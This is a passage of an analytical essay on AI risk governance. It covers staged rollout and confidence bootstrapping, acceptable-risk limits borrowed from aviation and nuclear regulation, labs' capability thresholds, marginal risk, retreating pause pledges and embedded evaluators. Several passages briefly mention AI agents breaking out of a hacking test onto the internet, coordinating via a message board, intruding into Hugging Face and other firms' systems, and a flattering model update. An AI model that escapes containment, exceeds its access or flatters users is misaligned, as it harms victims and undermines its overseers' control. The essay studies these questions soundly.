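Researchers who study driverless cars call this approach *confidence bootstrapping*. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes how Peter Bishop and colleagues formalised it. A firm starts with limited use, calculates a cautious lower bound on the chance of getting through the next period without a failure, and expands use as its failure-free record raises that bound.

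The calculation can include what the firm knew before it started. Suppose a block in the retailer's payment system makes the retailer 90% confident that the agent can never pay a refund twice. With no record, the chance that a stage of 10,000 conversations will be clean is at least 90%. After 30,000 clean conversations, that chance is at least 98.9%, even if the retailer assumes the worst possible failure rate for the case in which the block doesn't work. This is because a high rate would probably have caused a failure in the first 30,000 conversations, and a low rate would probably leave the next 10,000 clean.

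These figures assume that the agent and its customers stay the same, that failures occur independently and that reviewers notice every one. Fraudsters can violate the first assumption on purpose by finding a weakness during a small stage and waiting to exploit it until the agent handles more money. Salako and Muhammad add that records with too little detail can make a safety claim dangerously optimistic, even when analysts try to be cautious. The retailer should therefore record whether the agent refused a valid refund or paid a false one each time it was wrong, since the two errors hurt different people.

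### When learning from use is defensible

A cap on the expected number of failures offers little reassurance if one failure can kill someone. Learning from real use is easiest to defend when people can bear the harm from a single mistake, and when the firm soon finds out about the harm, can undo it, and can fix or stop the system before many more people use it. These conditions are close to Collingridge's description of a decision that is easy to correct.

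| | Limited | Visible | Reversible | Correctable before exposure grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds | Yes, with a cap on payouts | Mostly, through accounts and complaints | Mostly, with money | Yes, staff can take over |
| Slow psychological harm | Not always | Not for months or years | Sometimes | Only if the firm expands slowly enough |
| Help with cyberattacks | No | Often not, because attackers hide | Rarely | Partly, by closing accounts |
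| Harm from released weights | Depends on the model | Rarely | Depends on the harm | No, because nobody can recall the copies |

Wrong refund decisions largely meet the conditions for learning from a limited release, though a customer whose valid claim the agent refuses may give up without complaining. The retailer can find these cases by having staff review a sample of refusals. Dangerous advice is different because the retailer can't undo a customer's burn. It can keep passing the 200 daily conversations about dangerous products to staff, at a cost of $1,000 a day, while the agent learns its limits by handling ordinary orders.

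**Slow psychological harm.** Suppose a chatbot harms some users after six months, and the firm doubles its number of users every month. If it starts with 10,000, it will have 640,000 by the time the first harm appears, and none of the rollout's six stages will have given any warning. In *AI in education*, Behar (2025) fears that AI is weakening people's ability to think, and asks for the caution that society applies to drugs. To detect a harm like that, the firm would have to keep one stage small for at least as long as the harm takes to develop, and compare its users with similar people who don't use the chatbot.

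A public trial of a model capable of cyberattacks is hard to justify. One customer could use it to damage thousands of other people's computers, and detecting no attacks during the trial is weak evidence of safety when attackers hide what they do. A release limited to known cyber defenders is easier to justify because the firm can choose them, monitor their use and end their access.

A firm can learn from publishing a smaller model's weights before a larger one's, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, but it can't take back either set. Restricting who receives the weights may not help for long. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within days somebody had posted them online. Oman Observer's *The right way to regulate AI* (2024) recommends small experiments while people can still limit the damage, along with efforts to make the adoption of AI more reversible,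 whereas publishing weights makes it less reversible.

### Harm before release

Releasing a model to the public in stages does not prevent harm that occurs while the firm is still testing it, as in the break-in at Hugging Face. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," Marius Hobbhahn, the head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, wrote in a post quoted by Axios. Thieves could also steal a dangerous model that its developer had decided not to release. Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* therefore calls on governments to decide which systems are too risky to build and to require safety guarantees before development begins.

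This is a good objection to treating release as the start of the risk, but firms can apply the same method to internal tests. A firm could begin a hacking test with ten agents instead of more than a thousand, examine what they did and then add more. If it finds that one has reached the internet, it can stop the test before others do the same.

Even so, ten agents might never have organised themselves through a message board. Some harms arise only at scale, so a small release that goes well is weak evidence that a much larger one will too. The firm has to expand in modest steps and keep looking for new behaviour at each size. If a single agent could do irreversible damage, even the smallest release is too risky without containment that the firm has good reason to trust.

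*Cyber attacks?* (Blanchette and Vaast, 2026) responds to such incidents by calling for slower gains in AI capability and more anticipatory thinking in testing. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, has argued that testing is not enough and that countries must strengthen their defences (Stan, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*). The two proposals complement each other because better defences limit the damage from whatever testers fail to anticipate.

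### Calling any launch an experiment

A firm under pressure to release can describe almost any early launch as a way of learning. *Social Control of Technological Risks* notes that when nobody knows how many fish a fleet can safely catch, political pressure favours optimistic estimates, which leads to overfishing. An AI firm with investors waiting faces similar pressure to treat a lack of complaints as proof of safety.

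Outsiders can tell a trial from an ordinary launch by what the firm committed to in advance. Before a trial, the firm should write down what it wants to learn, how many people it will expose, who will look for harm, and which results would stop the next stage. If no plausible result would have stopped the launch, it wasn't a safety trial. OpenAI's small trial of its flattering GPT-4o update, for example, could show whether people liked it, but not whether it was good for them.

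A firm can also quietly change its rules after a disappointing result. Hindustan Times' *Companies need to prove their safety measures work* (2026) argues that auditors need full access during laboratory testing and after deployment, because models often behave differently with real-world data. Ravindran and Joshi (2026), in *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*, also call for independent checks, and for rules that give different users different levels of access. An auditor who sees the plan before the first stage and the records afterward can check whether the firm kept to its stopping rule.

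The firm also has a duty to the people it learns from. Volunteers in a drug trial agree to take part after doctors explain the risks, but the retailer's customers came for a refund and never agreed to join a trial. The retailer can tell them that the agent is still being tested, let them choose a person instead, and compensate anyone who loses money through the agent's mistakes. It should count that compensation as part of the cost of the trial, because otherwise an early launch will look cheaper than it is.

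## How much remaining risk is acceptable, and who decides

A firm that writes a stopping rule before a trial has to decide how many failures it will accept. It can choose any number if only its own money is at risk. But when failures can hurt other people, the firm gains from choosing a high number, so in many older industries a regulator sets or approves the limit.

### Limits in older industries

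The FAA expects any failure that could destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Regulators reached this figure by working backwards from experience. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of these came from failures in the aircraft's systems, which is one in ten million hours. Regulators then assumed that an airliner has about a hundred possible failures of this kind and gave each an equal share:

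1/10,000,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

The figure of one hundred was a round guess. If an aircraft had a thousand such possible failures, each could meet the limit and together they would still destroy an aircraft every million hours on average.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation uses an upper and a lower figure for the risk of death from accidents at a nuclear site. It expects nobody living nearby to face more than a 1 in 10,000 chance each year, and its inspectors don't normally press for improvements once the chance is below 1 in a million. For accidents that kill 100 people or more, the figures are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million a year.

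Between the two figures, and strictly below the lower one too, the operator has to make the risk *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP). Since *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), British courts have taken this to mean that an operator must adopt a precaution unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk it removes. ALARP is more demanding than Learned Hand's formula, under which the retailer can leave a conversation to the agent if passing it to staff costs $5 and prevents only $4 of harm. Under ALARP the retailer would have to pass it on, because $5 isn't grossly out of proportion to $4.

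French law requires a new railway or metro to be, overall, at least as safe as a comparable existing one, and the European railway standard EN 50126 describes the same principle. The refund agent would fail this test on dangerous products if staff give safer advice, though it might pass on misread delivery dates. The rule works only if there is an existing system whose safety people already know and accept. The retailer can compare the agent with its staffed refund desk, but a frontier developer can compare a new model only with other recent models, whose risks are nearly as uncertain.

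### Thresholds that measure ability

AI firms instead set most of their limits as *capability thresholds*, which are levels of model ability at which a firm has said it will require stronger safeguards. The table gives one threshold each from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| Firm | Threshold | What crossing it triggers |
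|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI could replace all the firm's researchers and research engineers, or it doubles the pace of AI progress | Logs of all critical AI development work, ambitious security projects, alignment tests and risk reports that an outsider reviews |
| OpenAI | A model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, and not only before release |
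| Google DeepMind | A model helps people with modest resources to carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, adding expected harm "at severe scale" | Stronger protection of the model's weights, and a safety case that an internal body must accept before release |

Anthropic counts the pace of progress as doubled when one year brings as much progress as two years did before. For example, if AI systems had been improving ninefold a year, they would now have to improve 81-fold. The threshold also requires that AI plausibly caused much of the change and that the trend seem likely to speed up further. In a securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic said it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. OpenAI had crossed its own threshold two months earlier. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Astra was the first model the company placed at the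 "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

A capability threshold is a useful trigger because a firm can test what a model can do, whereas the chance of an attack also depends on unknown criminals. But capability is a hazard in Kaplan and Garrick's sense, meaning a source of danger, and the risk also depends on the safeguards. A model that can break into a power company is much less dangerous when only fifty known defenders can use it than when it is on a public website. Google's threshold does refer to expected harm, but doesn't quantify "severe".

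The firms therefore still have to decide how much risk to accept after they cross a threshold, and they describe that amount with words such as "sufficiently" and "acceptable". Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve firms' frameworks against practices from aviation, nuclear power and other industries. Every firm scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The scores cover only what the firms had written, not what they did, and several firms have since revised their documents. The 2026 versions from Anthropic and Google still don't state a maximum probability of a given harm. OpenAI is rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

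In the standard process that Ziosi and colleagues describe, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk before it analyses anything, so pressure to release a finished model to waiting customers can't influence the choice.

### Marginal risk

*Marginal risk* is the risk a release adds to a chosen baseline, such as the risk from models already available. If criminals can already download an equally capable model with no safeguards, keeping a new one from them protects almost nobody. Google uses this reasoning when judging whether a model that could help with an attack is safe enough to release. It considers the added risk likely to be low if other public models are as capable and have weak safeguards.

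The trouble comes when each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose that existing models create a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a very destructive cyberattack. A firm releases a model that raises the chance by 10% and argues that this is a small addition. A rival then releases a model that adds 10% to the new level, and so on. After five releases the risk is

1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61

times what it was, an increase of about 61%, although nobody added more than 10% to what was there. Two more releases would nearly double the original risk. A limit of 25% above the starting level would have allowed the first two releases and stopped the third, which brings the total to 33%. The French railway rule avoids this problem because it allows no increase at each step.

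The baseline can also change partway through an assessment. Google defines its thresholds for misuse by comparison with a world without generative AI, but it may compare the model with rivals' models when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Marginal risk is also a better measure of some dangers than of others. An attacker who already has a good tool gains little from a second one, but each accident adds to the total harm. OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face didn't make it any less harmful for Anthropic's models to get into other companies' systems. Google seems to recognise this difference. It lists rivals' models among the things it may consider when judging safeguards against misuse, but not when judging safeguards against models that act against their developers' wishes.

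### Putting numbers on AI risk

The main argument for assessing models by marginal risk is that nobody can yet measure absolute risk. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective because the science is still developing. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold, or which safeguards would then be enough. Engineers can at least run two models on the same test and compare the results.

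Researchers have tried to produce absolute figures anyway, mostly by asking people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The median respondent gave a 5% or 10% chance, depending on how the question was worded, that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. Individual estimates vary widely. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2024) brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly and had them work through each other's arguments. Neither group moved much. The worried group ended with a median estimate of 20% for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group with 0.12%.

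Firms could more easily use forecasts that answer narrower questions. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the same institute asked experts in biology and biosecurity to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and fell back to 0.4% if safeguards on models and synthetic DNA orders were also strengthened. A firm could use these estimates to compare the risk added by a capability with the risk removed by safeguards. Most of the experts misjudged the timing, however. They expected no model to reach that level before 2030, but the researchers found that one already had.

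These are opinions, and most of them predate the models of 2026. A firm required to show that its risk was below one in 10,000 could probably find assumptions that gave that answer, as organisations in other industries have done with component failure rates.

But a firm can set a limit without measuring the risk. It can decide that it won't accept more than a given chance of killing a thousand people, and admit that it doesn't know whether it meets that limit. Stelling and colleagues argue that a firm that states no limit still sets one through the safeguards it chooses, but that outsiders can't examine that limit or see when it loosens. Marginal risk is also hard to measure. A model that scores 10% higher on a hacking test doesn't necessarily add 10% to the risk, and working out how much it adds takes the same knowledge about attackers and their targets.

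A rough estimate can also be enough for a decision. Spread over the 77 years to 2100, the sceptics' 0.12% is about one in 64,000 a year. The British upper figure for a nuclear accident that kills a hundred people is one in 100,000 a year. The comparison is unfair to AI because the sceptics' figure covers all the AI in the world and the British figure covers a single site, but it is also far too generous because the sceptics were forecasting a catastrophe for all of humanity. People whose estimates differ by a factor of 160 could still agree that the risk is higher than regulators accept elsewhere.

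### Rivals in the rules

Some firms openly tie their standards to what their competitors do. In April 2025 OpenAI said that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment, check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These are real conditions, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. The clause also lets the least careful developer influence everyone else's standards. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry.

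If Anthropic considers the industry's total risk high and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it requires itself to publish what it knows about rivals' models and safeguards and what it did to encourage regulation. When that reasoning is a major factor in the decision, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, must both approve.

Anthropic's earlier policy went further, with a commitment, quoted by PC Gamer, to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if their abilities outpaced the firm's safety procedures. Anthropic removed that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reports that one executive told TIME unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

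Anthropic explains this reason more fully in the policy itself, arguing that total risk depends on all developers. If the careful ones stopped while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic adds that this situation hasn't arisen yet but seems likely enough to prepare for.

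In Gan's model of the race, a lab that slows down alone achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would. This supports Anthropic's concern, but it also means that stopping alone does some good. Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge in 2023. A promise to stop matters most when stopping is hard, so a firm that withdraws it as stopping gets harder gives outsiders little reason to rely on its next promise. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers believe the firm broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such commitments by AI labs worthless.

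Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a model that crosses the automated-research threshold and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every rival with such a model has strong safeguards, it will wait until its own are at least as good. Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is when the race is most dangerous. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, and it delayed training its next model in November 2026, but outsiders can't hold it to delays it hasn't promised.

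Other firms have moved the same way. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* says reviewers for a 2026 Future of Life Institute report found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at specified danger levels. The institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk, and several of its reviewers share its views, which is a reason for caution about its grades (the best was Anthropic's C+). This possible bias matters less for the finding about pledges, since anyone can compare the old documents with the new.

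Google offers a reason similar to Anthropic's. It recommends its highest level of security for models that could automate its own AI research, but says that such measures protect society only if every relevant developer adopts them. This is a sound point about stolen models, because thieves will go to the least protected firm, but a firm should still guard against accidents with its own models.

### Who checks the decision

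At Anthropic, the chief executive and an officer responsible for the policy make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is good enough. Google leaves this decision to "the appropriate governance function". The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the governance section thin and objects that the framework relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that "we can't trust them completely to tell us about the safety of models". He said published tests may not reflect how firms use a model internally, sometimes with safeguards switched off (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*).

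Some outsiders have worked inside the firms since October 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had given a team from METR access much like that of its own employees. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and the internal tools that Anthropic's own risk teams use, and staff are encouraged to talk to them as colleagues. METR publishes its conclusions, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove material in a few categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models are built, but METR may tell the public whether it thinks a removal was justified.

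These rights matter in practice. When METR reported in November 2026 on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Readers could learn that the missing evidence mattered, but they had to take METR's word for what it showed.

Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would give outside evaluators "employee-like access". In November, OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment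 Pilot with OpenAI*.

OpenAI's terms are tighter than Anthropic's. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team ignored an alert. Apollo could report this if it found the alert in the records. If it didn't, and OpenAI wouldn't confirm the engineer's account, Apollo might be able to report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

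Assessors must involve OpenAI before talking substantively with any employee who isn't on an approved list, and none of them can read the company's internal messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. An assessor with access to staff messages might have learned of the May sighting of the agents' message board. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but concludes that it falls short of what Altman promised.

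Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. METR can publish its findings, whereas bank examiners usually keep their reports confidential. But METR can't order a company to change what it does, as a bank regulator can.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that leading AI firms signed in September 2026, extends outside checking to more companies. The signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have since agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire auditors by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). Minimum standards for the firms' internal controls are due a month later, so the firms will choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors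 should check.

An auditor can check whether a firm ran the tests it promised and whether the right people approved the results, but will find it much harder to judge whether a risk is "sufficiently" small if the firm hasn't said how small that is. Anthropic itself thinks it would be best for third parties to govern all the leading developers, deciding which must argue that their systems are safe and whether the arguments are good enough. Nuclear operators in Britain already work under a system like this, in which they write the safety case and a regulator with published limits can refuse it.
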